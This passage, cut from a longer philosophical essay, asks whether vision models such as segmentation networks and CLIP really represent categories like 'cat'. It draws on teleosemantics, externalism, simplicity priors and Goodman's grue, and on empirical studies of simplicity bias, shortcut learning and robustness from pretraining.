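Millikan favors food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it got them something to eat. Neander favors the small dark moving thing, because that is what the frog's visual system responds to. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake on Millikan's view but not on Neander's. Fodor argued that the history of selection can't settle which description is right, since the frogs ate the same meals under either one. Indoor training raises a similar difficulty for the cat model, because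 every cat it got right in training was also an indoor cat.

The philosopher Elliott Sober offers a partial answer with the example of a toy that sorts balls through holes of different sizes. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, the balls that reach the bottom are green, but they get there because they are small. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* their size. Two properties can therefore coincide in every case even though only one explains the outcome.

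The network that marks indoor cats and outdoor dogs has a tendency that never affected its output on a training image. Because marking outdoor dogs never helped to lower the loss, a defender of teleosemantics could say that training did not select for it, and that the network makes an error when it marks a dog on a lawn. We wanted a theory that gives this verdict, and one based on correlation alone can't.

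The choice between "cat" and "indoor cat" is harder. If the network uses only the animal's shape, the cat's being indoors played no part in its success. But if it also uses sofas and carpets as clues, those clues helped lower the loss, and training selected partly for tracking them. The answer teleosemantics gives then depends on how the network found the cats, which the masks do not record. Even if the answer is "cat", which makes marking the dog on the lawn an error, a network that marks the dog will still mark it.

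Coelho Mollo and Millière apply teleosemantics to neural networks. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), requires that an internal state have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and that a history of selection have given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that language models can meet both conditions without receiving images. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. For the second condition, they rely mainly on training with human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and may prefer the more truthful ones. Since the truth of an answer depends on the world, this training can select for states that track the world.

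In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on paired images and captions, has this kind of grounding. For a batch of four images with four captions, CLIP's training raises the similarity of the four correct pairs and lowers it for the twelve incorrect ones. They see no obvious way for this to give the model a function that concerns anything beyond the images and captions. In a 2026 post about the paper, they still hold that a model with image input needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels.

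Like human feedback, segmentation training relies on people's judgments. An annotator marks a region because they judge that a cat is there, so the standard for success has something to do with cats. But the annotator usually sees the same image as the model. If a lifelike toy fools every annotator, the loss rewards the model for masking it as a cat. The training therefore selects for agreement with annotators' judgments about where there is a cat, which are usually correct.

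Cojocariu raises a related objection about language models. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that evolution selected for functions such as feeding and fleeing, while training selects language models for producing adequate language. According to Cojocariu, language models get their connection with the world second-hand from human raters. The objection is somewhat weaker for a segmentation model, because its images are photographs of real cats, but people still decide what counts as success.

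Robots may partly escape this dependence. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss newer models that learn from images, language and movement together, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Training selects some of these models' internal states because those states help the system act successfully. A robot that tries to grasp a picture of a cup will close its hand on nothing, however an annotator labels the picture. Such failures can train the robot to distinguish objects from pictures of them, but only for the objects and places it encounters in training.

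### Borrowing a meaning from other speakers

Externalism is the view that what a speaker means can depend on things outside the speaker's head. In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam pointed out that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still meant elm because he relied on other speakers who could tell them apart. Saul Kripke described how a name passes from one speaker to the next, so that people can talk about someone they know almost nothing about.

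Tyler Burge describes a patient who tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge argues that the patient had a false belief about arthritis all along, even though he would have applied the word to the wrong cases. Perhaps a model that marks dogs on lawns as cats is in a similar position, because it responds to an English word, and in English "cat" doesn't apply to dogs.

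It isn't clear that a model satisfies the conditions for borrowing. Kripke requires that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from, and Burge's patient was willing to defer to his doctor. A segmentation model has no obvious counterpart to such an intention. Training adjusts the model when its masks are wrong, but training normally ends before anyone uses the model.

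Coelho Mollo and Millière have a less demanding view of borrowing. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human communication, so it could be another link in the same chain of communication. In their 2026 post, they acknowledge the important difference that language models depend on such chains completely. Someone who has only heard of uranium has at least seen and handled other metals.

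Even if a network can borrow a word's meaning from the people who use it, the borrowed meaning need not affect which pixels the network marks. Suppose a team trains two networks from the same random starting weights on the same indoor masks. One receives the word "cat" with each mask, and the other receives "catdog", an invented word for a cat indoors or a dog outdoors. If the team gives both words the same numerical code, the networks will end up identical and will mark the same pixels in any photograph, including one of a lawn. An externalist could still say that one has a word for cats and the other a word for catdogs, because their words come from people who use them differently.

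Externalism can therefore explain why a mask is wrong, but it doesn't make the network more likely to get it right. An open-vocabulary model gives "cat" and "catdog" different codes, and its text encoder may have learned a lot about cats from earlier training. That information could affect the mask on the lawn, but it would have the same effect whether or not externalism is true.

### Meaning for the user and for the system

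A user who types "cat" and gets back a mask will assume that those pixels show a cat. This interpretation has a definite meaning and can be false, whatever happens inside the network. Similarly, people in a building take a smoke alarm to mean that there may be a fire, although burnt toast can also set it off. In a model with a fixed list of categories, renaming the "cat" output would change only the user's interpretation.

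Philosophers disagree on the separate question of whether the output also means something to the system. In a comment below the 2026 post, Wolfgang Stegemann argues that all the meaning comes from people, who produce the training data, set the targets and interpret the results. A thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and he thinks adding causal complexity makes no difference in principle. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some internal states of language models are about the world and can represent it incorrectly. They explicitly don't claim that the models understand anything.

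The two questions call for different evidence. We can find out what "cat" means to users by asking them or looking at how they use the word, but to find out what the network tracks, we have to test it on new images or examine how it works inside. Agreement between users about the word "person" doesn't show whether a vehicle will detect someone under a tarpaulin.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider that a model's states might be about something for which people have no concept. Its training is very different from a human life, so the features that helped it succeed may not match the ones people notice. A state might track some mixture of fur texture, posture and furniture that coincides with cats indoors. Users would call it a cat detector and would notice no problem until the model was given outdoor images.

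## The reply from simplicity

A natural reply to the underdetermination argument is that a good learner prefers the simplest rule that fits its data. "Mark cats" is simpler than "mark cats until 2030 and dogs afterwards", so the learner will still mark cats in 2031, even though no mask in its training set required it to. Scientists rely on the same preference when they ignore the theory that gravity will reverse next Tuesday, although it fits every observation so far.

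According to this reply, both rules have the same loss, but there is also a simplicity prior, a preference for simpler rules among those that fit. Engineers can write this preference into the training, or it can result from how the network is built.

### Weighing rules by their length

Suppose we write each rule as a computer program and count the bits. A rule of L bits gets the prior weight

P(rule) = 2^(−L)

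so each extra bit halves the weight. If no program is the beginning of another, all the weights together add up to at most 1, and we can treat them as probabilities. Training then multiplies each weight by the probability that the rule gives to the human masks. Assuming the masks contain no mistakes, this is 0 for a rule that contradicts any of them and 1 for a rule that reproduces them all. The ratio between two rules that both fit therefore stays what it was before training.

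Suppose the intended rule takes 200 bits and the date-dependent rule takes 230. Of the extra 30 bits, about 15 pick out one day in a century, and the other 15 could specify the second animal and the switch to it. The intended rule is then 2^30 (about a billion) times as probable. A working cat detector would need far more than 200 bits, but only the difference in length affects the odds.

Up to 2^30 rules of 230 bits could consist of the intended rule plus a 30-bit exception, and together they could weigh as much as the intended rule. But their exceptions differ. One rule switches to dogs in 2030, another switches to foxes in 2041, and a third ignores cats in garages. If a weighted vote of all the rules decides how to label a new photograph, most of these rivals will still pick out the cat, because the photograph doesn't fall under their exception. Contrived rivals are therefore a small threat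 even in large numbers.

Now suppose the training photographs come from homes where cats are the only furry things. The rule "mark anything furry" also reproduces every mask, and it may be shorter than the rule for cats.

| Rule | Length in bits | Weight compared with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cats (intended) | 200 | 1 |
| Cats until 2030, dogs afterwards | 230 | about 1 in a billion |
| Anything furry | 150 | about 1,100 trillion |

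The shortcut beats the intended rule by 2^50. The formula that dismissed the date-dependent rule dismisses the intended one even more firmly.

Learning theory gives a reason to trust short rules. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that the bound on error comes close to mathematically justifying Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. There are few short rules, so it is unlikely that any of them would fit a lot of data by luck. With 10,000 images and 99% confidence, the bound is 1.09% for a class of 2^150 rules, 1.43% for 2^200 and 1.64% for 2^230. All three are low, but they apply only to new photographs from the same homes.

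### Which language counts the bits

Goodman objected that simplicity depends on the language used to state the rules. Someone whose language has a short word for "cat until 2030, dog afterwards" might write that rule in 200 bits and need 230 for "cat". The odds would then favor the rule we wanted to exclude by a billion to one.

The usual answer is the invariance theorem, a basic result about the length of programs. Let K_P(x) be the length of the shortest program in language P that produces the output x. If P and Q are both universal, meaning that each can express any computation, then there is a constant c such that

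|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c for every x

This is because we can write an interpreter for Q in the language P. Putting it in front of any program in Q gives a program in P, so the shortest program in P is longer than the shortest in Q by at most the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

The theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter, and the limit, c, doesn't grow with the complexity of x. But c could easily be thousands of bits, while the two cat rules differ by only 30. If c is 1,000, changing languages could add 1,000 bits to one rule and remove 1,000 from the other, so a rule is certain to stay shorter only if it leads by more than 2,000 bits. A change of 30 bits in each cat rule would be enough to reverse their order.

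Aaronson accepts that vocabulary could matter for predicting the color of emeralds, but he suggests separating the overhead a language adds from the way hypotheses lengthen as learning problems get larger. Someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" and "blue" once and reuse the definitions. The definitions stay the same length while the hypotheses get longer, so the overhead matters less and less. He calls grue a "small-n effect", where n is the size of the learning problem. This is reassuring about a large body of science, but less so about one category, where a few bits could decide between two rules.

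He also describes languages that differ in more than vocabulary. One language may allow expressions inside expressions to any depth, while another stops at two levels. Some hypotheses could then be exponentially longer in the second language. Newton's mechanics might seem as complicated as the old astronomy of circles upon circles to someone who had never learned about differential equations, because they could use it only through an enormous table of solutions. Their judgment would result from a real gap in what they could express.

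Networks differ in a similar way, but nobody has to choose a language for a given network, because its architecture and inputs already make some rules easy to express and others hard. A model that receives only pixels cannot follow "cats until 2030, dogs afterwards" unless something in the image reveals the date, but it can follow "indoor cats and outdoor dogs", because walls and grass are visible.

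Changing a network's inputs changes the language its rules are expressed in, and so can change which rules are simple. A color image has a red, a green and a blue channel. Suppose an engineer swaps the green and blue channels of every photograph taken from 2030 on, then trains a network on earlier photographs to find green things. If the network learns the simple rule of looking for high values in the second channel, that rule will be grue-like, because it picks out green things in photographs taken before 2030 and blue things in later ones.

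This greatly weakens Goodman's objection. Which of two rules a given network can express more easily is a fact about the network and doesn't depend on the words people use. But the network's ranking of rules by simplicity may not match that of the people who drew the masks.

### Simplicity and direct measurement

In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Luigi Scorzato tries to remove simplicity's dependence on language. He first takes any theory, however contrived, and defines a symbol Ξ that equals 0 exactly when all the theory's laws hold. The whole theory can then be written as "Ξ = 0", which is as short as a theory can be. He concludes that the length of the shortest program fails as a standard for choosing theories because it depends on the language, and a suitable language can support any conclusion.

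His remedy is to restrict what counts as a direct measurement. A single direct measurement has to give a central value with a convex range of error around it, meaning that the range includes everything between any two of its points. A thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1°C but not "either 20 ± 1°C or 30 ± 1°C".

Grue fails this test. Suppose we first examine a green emerald very close to the switching time, using a device that measures color and a clock accurate to within a minute. The result is one range of colors around green and one range of times on both sides of the switch. Described in terms of grue and bleen, the same result covers two separate cases, because the emerald is grue if we first examined it before the switch and bleen if we first examined it after.

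One could object that a different instrument might measure grue directly. Scorzato replies that we can choose which words are basic but not which quantities our instruments can measure. Either a grue detector with one unbroken range of error would have to be less precise than the color meter and the clock, which would make the grue theory less accurate, or the theory would have to introduce a new measurable quantity, which would make it longer.

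He uses this to define the epistemic complexity of a theory M:

C(M) = the minimum length of the assumptions, over all formulations equivalent to M

Two formulations are equivalent only if they agree logically and allow the same measurements with the same precision. "Ξ = 0" generally fails the second condition.

A similar asymmetry appears when a cat is sitting on a covered porch and we can't decide whether the porch is indoors. In ordinary vocabulary, the animal is a cat either way. If we instead use "catdog" for cats indoors or dogs outdoors, and "dogcat" for the reverse, the animal is a catdog if the porch counts as indoors and a dogcat if it doesn't. Someone who started with those words would have to record the animal and the setting separately to avoid losing information.

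Scorzato presents his proposal as a description of how scientists choose theories, to be tested against cases where scientists agree. He doesn't claim that simpler theories are more likely to be right in the future. The proposal also gives little protection against shortcuts, because many shortcuts are easy to measure. No instrument measures whether something is a cat, but a light meter can measure the brightness of a photograph directly and with an acceptable range of error.

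### How random networks were sampled

The argument so far assumes that learners are biased toward simplicity. Researchers have tested whether real networks have this bias by giving them random weights and recording what they compute before any training.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network small enough to study in detail. It has seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 units and one binary output. The inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 zeros and ones, one output for each combination, fully describes what the network does. There are 2^128 such strings, about 3 × 10^38, and the network can produce almost all of them.

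The team drew weights at random up to 10 billion times and counted how often each string appeared. If all strings were equally likely, seeing any string twice would be almost impossible. Instead, some appeared again and again. The results closely fit the formula

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128)

where r is a string's rank from most to least frequent. According to the formula, the top string has a probability of about 1.1%, and the probabilities span an estimated 39 orders of magnitude. That estimate extends the curve far beyond anything 10 billion samples could show directly.

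The frequent strings were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with a method related to file compression, which gives a low value to a string with a lot of repetition. A string of 128 zeros is very simple by this measure, and a random-looking one is complex. They had expected this result from a general limit on the probability of an output x:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b)

K(x) is the estimated complexity of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. The limit has the same form as the prior 2^(−L), but with complexity measured relative to the network. A simple string could still be improbable, though random samples usually fall near the limit. Results were similar for other complexity measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the string, and for a larger network that assigned labels to 1,000 photographs.

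Every network in the study had the bias, so the networks might have generalized well for some other reason. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the bias to address this. They used ten-layer networks with a different kind of unit, for which a larger spread in the initial weights weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64.

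About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly. A learner that picked one at random did no better on the test than guessing. When the target function was simple, networks with a strong bias toward simplicity did well, and those with a weaker bias did significantly worse. Both did badly when the target was very complex.

The strength of the bias matters because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. There are about a million functions of complexity 20 and a billion of complexity 30. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), a function of complexity 30 is about a thousandth as likely as one of complexity 20, and the two groups have the same total probability. If it falls only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), the more complex group is 32 times as likely in total. In the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as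 likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that together they had most of the probability.

Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern when networks learned to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, though they couldn't calculate the probabilities for systems of that size. This is good evidence for the first half of the reply, that networks favor simple functions and that this preference helps them.

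This result is weaker evidence about meaning, because the training and test inputs came from the same distribution. The test was like training a cat model on half the photographs from a house and testing it on the other half. Another problem is that the strongly biased networks most often settled on a function simpler than the target. A learner whose target is "cat" might also settle on something simpler.

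### When the simplest feature wins

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to find out what a network does when a simple feature and a complex one both predict the label. Their example is telling white swans from bears. A classifier that uses only color gets most of them right but fails on polar bears. One that uses shape could be nearly perfect, but shape is more complicated to learn.

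They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes. In their simplest feature, one class has high values and the other has low values, so one cut separates them. In a more complex feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Each feature predicted the label perfectly.

To see which features a trained network used, the researchers scrambled a feature by replacing its values in the test examples with those from other examples chosen at random. Scrambling the simple feature lowered the networks' accuracy to chance. Accuracy didn't change when all the complex features were scrambled, even with 249 of them and only one simple feature. The networks reached 100% accuracy when the simple feature was missing, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

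The same happened with the joined pictures of digits and vehicles that Lee and colleagues later used in their tests. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to use the vehicle alone.

Nothing in the labels in these experiments favored the complex features, so Shah and colleagues made the simple feature predict the wrong label in 5% of cases and left the complex ones perfectly predictive. The networks still relied on the simple feature and reached about 95% test accuracy, although 100% was possible. Their training accuracy was at least 98%, so they had apparently memorized most of the exceptions without using the complex features that explained them.

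This result is worse than the prior 2^(−L) would lead us to expect. If annotators mislabel 1% of images, each image that contradicts the 150-bit shortcut but fits the intended rule multiplies the odds in favor of the intended rule by 0.99/0.01, or 99. Eight such images would overcome the shortcut's advantage of 2^50. In the experiment, one example in 20 contradicted the simple feature. Either the complex features were extremely long rules in the networks' own language, or training doesn't weigh rules the way the formula does. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that many studies have found that networks learn simple functions before complex ones, which may be part of the explanation.

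Two standard remedies did little. Combining several independently trained networks and training on examples altered to cause mistakes (adversarial training) both produced models that still ignored every complex feature.

These datasets are artificial. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers used such data because they lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature, and it proposes one for networks with a single hidden layer. Networks trained on more natural images seem to have a less extreme bias toward simplicity. For example, the segmentation networks that Achara and colleagues trained still labeled most of the birds correctly. Mingard and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues as a warning that too strong a preference for simplicity makes complex functions hard to find.

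The preference can also do harm without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* reports that a model may do worse on one group than another only because that group is more complex for the model, even if the training data contains equal numbers of both. A cat model could do poorly on an unusual breed even if the training data included plenty of photographs of it.

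### Features that are easy to extract

A network can also learn to rely on a feature because it is large or prominent, which isn't quite the same as being simple. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

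They generated data with two features and varied both properties. The core feature always predicted the label 90% of the time. The shortcut was never more predictive than that, but it had a larger scale in the input, which made it more available. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so they measured the excess:

Shortcut bias = the network's reliance on the shortcut − an ideal classifier's reliance on it

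When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on that feature even though it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear models, which can only add up weighted inputs, showed almost none.

A mathematical analysis of wide networks with one hidden layer gives a simple condition. Let a be a feature's scale and μ a measure of its predictivity, namely how far the average of each class lies from the boundary between them. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature if

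a(shortcut) × μ(shortcut) > a(core) × μ(core)

A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The shortcut therefore needs a scale only about 24% larger to win. The derivation uses several approximations, so this number is only a rough guide to real networks.

In images, size can have the same effect as scale. Hermann and colleagues made pictures of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on whichever shape was larger. It relied more on a large circle than on a small square even when the circle was less predictive. This may help explain why backgrounds have so much influence, since the background often covers more of a photograph than the animal does.

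They found the same tendency in photographs of birds. As the background became a better predictor of the kind of bird, the networks became less accurate on birds shown against a background unusual for their kind, and their accuracy fell much more than an ideal classifier's would. Covering parts of the background or removing its color made the networks more accurate on those birds.

How easy a rule is for a network therefore depends on how many pixels a feature covers and how much those pixels vary, as well as on program length. People don't use the size of a background to decide what "waterbird" means. Hermann and colleagues also mention that image networks often classify by texture, while people define solid objects by their shape. A network that relies on texture might misclassify a hairless cat, because the cat's wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's than like fur. The networks in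 these experiments classified whole images. A segmentation network also has to find an object's outline, but it could still use texture to decide the object's category.

### Which rivals simplicity excludes

The reply works well against the rivals that philosophers invent, such as grue, and engineers have little reason to worry about rules of this kind. A rule that switches from cats to another animal on a certain date has to specify the date, the second animal and the switch. "Indoor cats and outdoor dogs" needs detectors for dogs and indoor scenes as well as for cats, so it is probably longer than "all cats" when written in terms of the features of almost any image network.

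A preference for simplicity favors the wrong rule when a feature is simpler than the category and accompanies it throughout the training distribution, as fur does in a home where only the cats are furry. Strengthening the preference would make the problem worse, and weakening it would let in the complex functions it was supposed to exclude. A photograph of a cat beside a dog, with only the cat masked, would rule out "anything furry" if the learner takes account of it, but that evidence comes from a new mask, not from the preference for simplicity.

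Sometimes the intended category is complicated, as "person" is for a vehicle, and "anything with a human face" is a shorter rule. If every person in the training photographs faces the camera, and the photographs contain no workers under tarpaulins and no faces on billboards, both rules could find the same people. A vehicle that followed the shorter rule would stop for a face on a billboard and might not stop for a worker under a tarpaulin.

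## The reply from broad pretraining

According to this reply, the masks only have to pick out a category that the model has already learned, not define it. A vehicle's model would be less likely to treat "person" as "anything with a human face" if it had already learned from pictures of people seen from behind, bent over or half hidden. Most current models do learn from such pictures in pretraining, which uses large, varied data and comes before any training on masks. Similarly, "indoors" may be a good stand-in for "cat" in one team's photographs, but it doesn't fit pictures of cats in snow or in cartoons.

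### How varied examples remove cues

Let a cue be any yes-or-no property of an image, such as showing a sofa or having a bright top left corner. A cue fits the labels if it is present in every image labeled "cat" and absent from all the others. Imagine a million cues that each vary at random, like a separate coin toss for every image. One of them matches the label on a single image with probability 1/2 and on 30 images with probability (1/2)^30, or about one in a billion. The expected number that still fit after 30 images is

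1,000,000 × (1/2)^30 ≈ 0.001

so 30 images would almost certainly eliminate them all. A cue that always accompanies the category, and never appears without it, survives any number of images.

Many real cues fall between these extremes. This table shows how many images it takes to reduce a million cues to an expected 0.001, depending on how often each cue matches the label:

| Cue matches the label | Images needed |
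|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 30 |
| 95% of the time | about 400 |
| 99.9% of the time | about 20,700 |
| Always | No number is enough |

The calculation assumes that the images vary independently. Thirty frames from a video of one cat on one sofa provide little more information than a single image, and a million photographs taken in the same house all show the same house. An image rules out a cue when it shows the cue without the category or the category without the cue, so variety matters more than the number of images.

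It also assumes that a learner abandons a cue after a single mismatch, which networks don't always do. The networks Shah and colleagues trained kept relying on a simple feature that was wrong 5% of the time.

### Training on images and captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. Its training is called contrastive because it compares matching pairs with mismatched ones. Each step works as follows:

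1. An image encoder turns every image in a batch into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for every caption.
2. The program computes the cosine similarity between each image and each caption, which is 1 if their vectors point in the same direction.
3. For each image, it converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1 over all the captions.
4. The loss for the image is −log of the probability of its own caption. The program calculates a matching loss for each caption over all the images, and then adjusts both encoders to lower the total.

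If s(i, j) is the similarity between image i and caption j, the probability in step 3 is

p(i) = exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s(i, j)/τ)

where τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. With four captions and τ = 0.05, suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other three. Its own caption then gets a probability of 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. If all four similarities were equal, the probability would be 0.25 and the loss 1.39.

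To classify a new image, a user has the model compare it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and takes the best match. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the model gets no labeled examples for the task.

If a batch contains images of a cat on a sofa and a dog on a sofa, the sofa doesn't help to match the images with their captions, so the encoders have to represent the animals. But if only one image in the batch shows a sofa, and its caption mentions it, the sofa alone may be enough to find the right caption. Contrastive training therefore rewards any feature that helps to match images with text, including the background.

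A segmentation model inherits the results of broad pretraining when it starts from encoders trained that way. Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3's encoders on 5.4 billion image-text pairs before the model received any masks, and these encoders contain about 750 million of its 850 million parameters. Training on masks then adjusted the encoders at lower learning rates than the newly added parts. Captions about cats in many settings had therefore already shaped the code for "cat". Such a model might still mark a cat on a lawn even if all its training masks came from indoor images.

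### SAM 3 on unfamiliar images

COCO-O tests whether a model still finds COCO's categories in sketches, cartoons, paintings and other unusual images. The table gives the average precision of the boxes that SAM 3 and three earlier models drew around objects.

| Model | COCO | COCO-O |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 |
| LLMDet-L | 55.6 | 49.8 |
| Grounding DINO-T | 45.7 | 35.3 |
| OWLv2 | 38.2 | 42.4 |

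SAM 3 does almost as well on COCO-O as on COCO. A model that recognized cats by the photographic texture of their fur would probably do much worse on sketches. But the two test sets contain different images, and OWLv2 scored higher on COCO-O than on COCO, so a small drop doesn't prove that the change in style had little effect.

A comparison of encoders is better evidence that pretraining matters. Carion and colleagues trained versions of SAM 3 on the same collection of masks, starting from different encoders. They used shorter training runs, so the scores are lower than those of the finished model.

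| Pretrained encoder | SAM 3's benchmark (cgF1) | COCO-O |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, with its own text encoder | 43.2 | 42.5 |
| Perception Encoder, with a separate text encoder | 38.1 | 39.6 |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 35.3 | 31.9 |
| Hiera, used in SAM 2 | 32.8 | 22.0 |

Perception Encoder, which SAM 3 uses, beat Hiera by 10.4 points on the benchmark and by 20.5 on COCO-O. The masks were the same, so the difference came from the encoders. This supports the reply, but the encoders differ in design as well as pretraining data, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

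The mask data can also be broad, and again the kind of data matters as well as the amount. In another set of short runs, the team started with 15 existing datasets and added either a little of its high-quality data or a lot of its synthetic data. The high-quality data included fine-grained food and drink terms such as "kefir", while the synthetic data used only more general images and phrases.

| Data added | cgF1, general phrases | cgF1, food and drink |
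|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 20.5 |
| 1% of the high-quality data (about 1.5 million image-phrase pairs) | 30.8 | 33.4 |
| 45% of the synthetic data (about 765 million pairs) | 34.5 | 30.1 |

The synthetic data helped more with general phrases, which both collections covered. The high-quality data helped more with food and drink, despite being about 500 times smaller, because it included the right kind of example. Its labels were also more accurate, but not by enough to make it better on general phrases.

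Hard negatives add variety to the phrases instead of the images. The model's presence score on the benchmark was 0.44 with no hard negatives, 0.62 with five per image and 0.68 with 30, again in short training runs. The localization score hardly changed, from 62.4 to 62.8. Without hard negatives, the model had apparently learned to outline objects but not when to withhold a mask. Because hard negatives come from the model's own mistakes, each one was direct evidence against a rule the model had been using.

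### Missing knowledge or a wrong category

SAM 3 does much worse on RF100-VL, a benchmark of specialized image collections. Its average precision there is 15.2 without further training and 36.5 after fine-tuning on ten examples. Carion and colleagues acknowledge that the model struggles with fine-grained terms outside its training domains, such as aircraft types and medical terms, especially in unusual images such as thermal ones.

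These failures may come from missing knowledge rather than wrongly learned categories. Putnam couldn't tell elms from beeches because he knew too little about trees, not because he had attached the wrong rule to "elm". In a segmentation model, missing knowledge should produce missing masks or scattered mistakes, while a wrong rule should produce mistakes that follow a pattern, such as marking the dog in every outdoor scene. An average score of 15.2 doesn't show which kind of mistake the model made. The improvement after ten examples doesn't show this either, because examples can teach an unknown word, correct a wrong rule or convey how a particular dataset uses its labels.

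For food terms, missing knowledge seems the better explanation. In one experiment, the SAM 3 team withheld the food and drink domain from training. They then labeled new images for fine-grained food terms by prompting the model with broader terms that it handled well, and used the language models that check masks to remove bad results. Training on this data greatly improved the model's score, with no human annotation in that domain. The model could evidently already outline much of the food but lacked the specific names.

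Some of CLIP's mistakes look more like the result of a wrong rule. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports that when CLIP had to choose between "crab" and "spider", it correctly identified only 42% of spiders on a beach, below the 50% expected from guessing. A general bias toward "crab" could explain this, but these were the hardest images in the test, which suggests that the beach itself made CLIP more likely to choose "crab".

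*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) removed background information from a large CLIP model. It used a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly each of 4,096 components in the last four layers was related to backgrounds or locations. Switching off those rated 3 or higher made CLIP more robust on photographs of birds in unusual settings. Removing components can't teach a model anything new about birds, so CLIP must already have had the knowledge to avoid some of its mistakes.

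SAM 3's users can correct it by drawing boxes around objects it missed or marked wrongly. In simulations, three such boxes raised cgF1 by 21.6 points over the phrase alone. Perfect manual correction of three objects would have raised the score by 19.6 points, so only 2.0 points can be credited to the model applying the corrections to other objects. The 21.6-point gain is therefore not strong evidence that a few examples can convey the intended category.

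### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

When CLIP appeared, it handled unfamiliar images much better than earlier models, and it wasn't clear why. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the number of training images, their variety, the captions used in training, the phrases used in testing and the contrastive loss.

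They compared accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with accuracy on related test sets such as sketches. More accurate models tend to do better on both, so they used a measure called effective robustness:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is its accuracy on the other test set, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy we would expect on that other set from an ImageNet-trained model with the same acc₁. Suppose ImageNet-trained models that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on the other set. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the other set then has an effective robustness of 6 points.

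To test the effect of language, the team recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some models on these captions and others on the category labels for the same photographs. The models trained on captions were no more robust than those trained on labels.

They then used about 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr, which are more varied than ImageNet's. A CLIP model trained on them scored 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the shifted test sets. A second model learned first from the images alone, then from labels found by searching the captions for category names. The search produced labels for only 11% of the images, but the model still scored 35.7% and 18.8%, and its effective robustness was similar to the CLIP model's.

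Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the variety of its training images. More images of the same kind improved accuracy but not effective robustness, and the contrastive loss and the test phrases contributed little or nothing. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to use a varied collection that nobody had labeled by hand. However, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

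If they are right, training eliminates rival rules mainly through the varied images, as in the calculation with random cues, rather than through captions that explain what "cat" means. The words indicate which of the model's categories the user wants.

### Backgrounds that still mislead

Even a huge collection has gaps, because people photograph some things mostly in certain places. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test set built from about 13,000 wildlife photographs. For each of 45 kinds of animal, it has an easy group of photographs with one background and a hard group with another. One CLIP model recognized 97.62% of polar bears on snow but only 70.91% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees.

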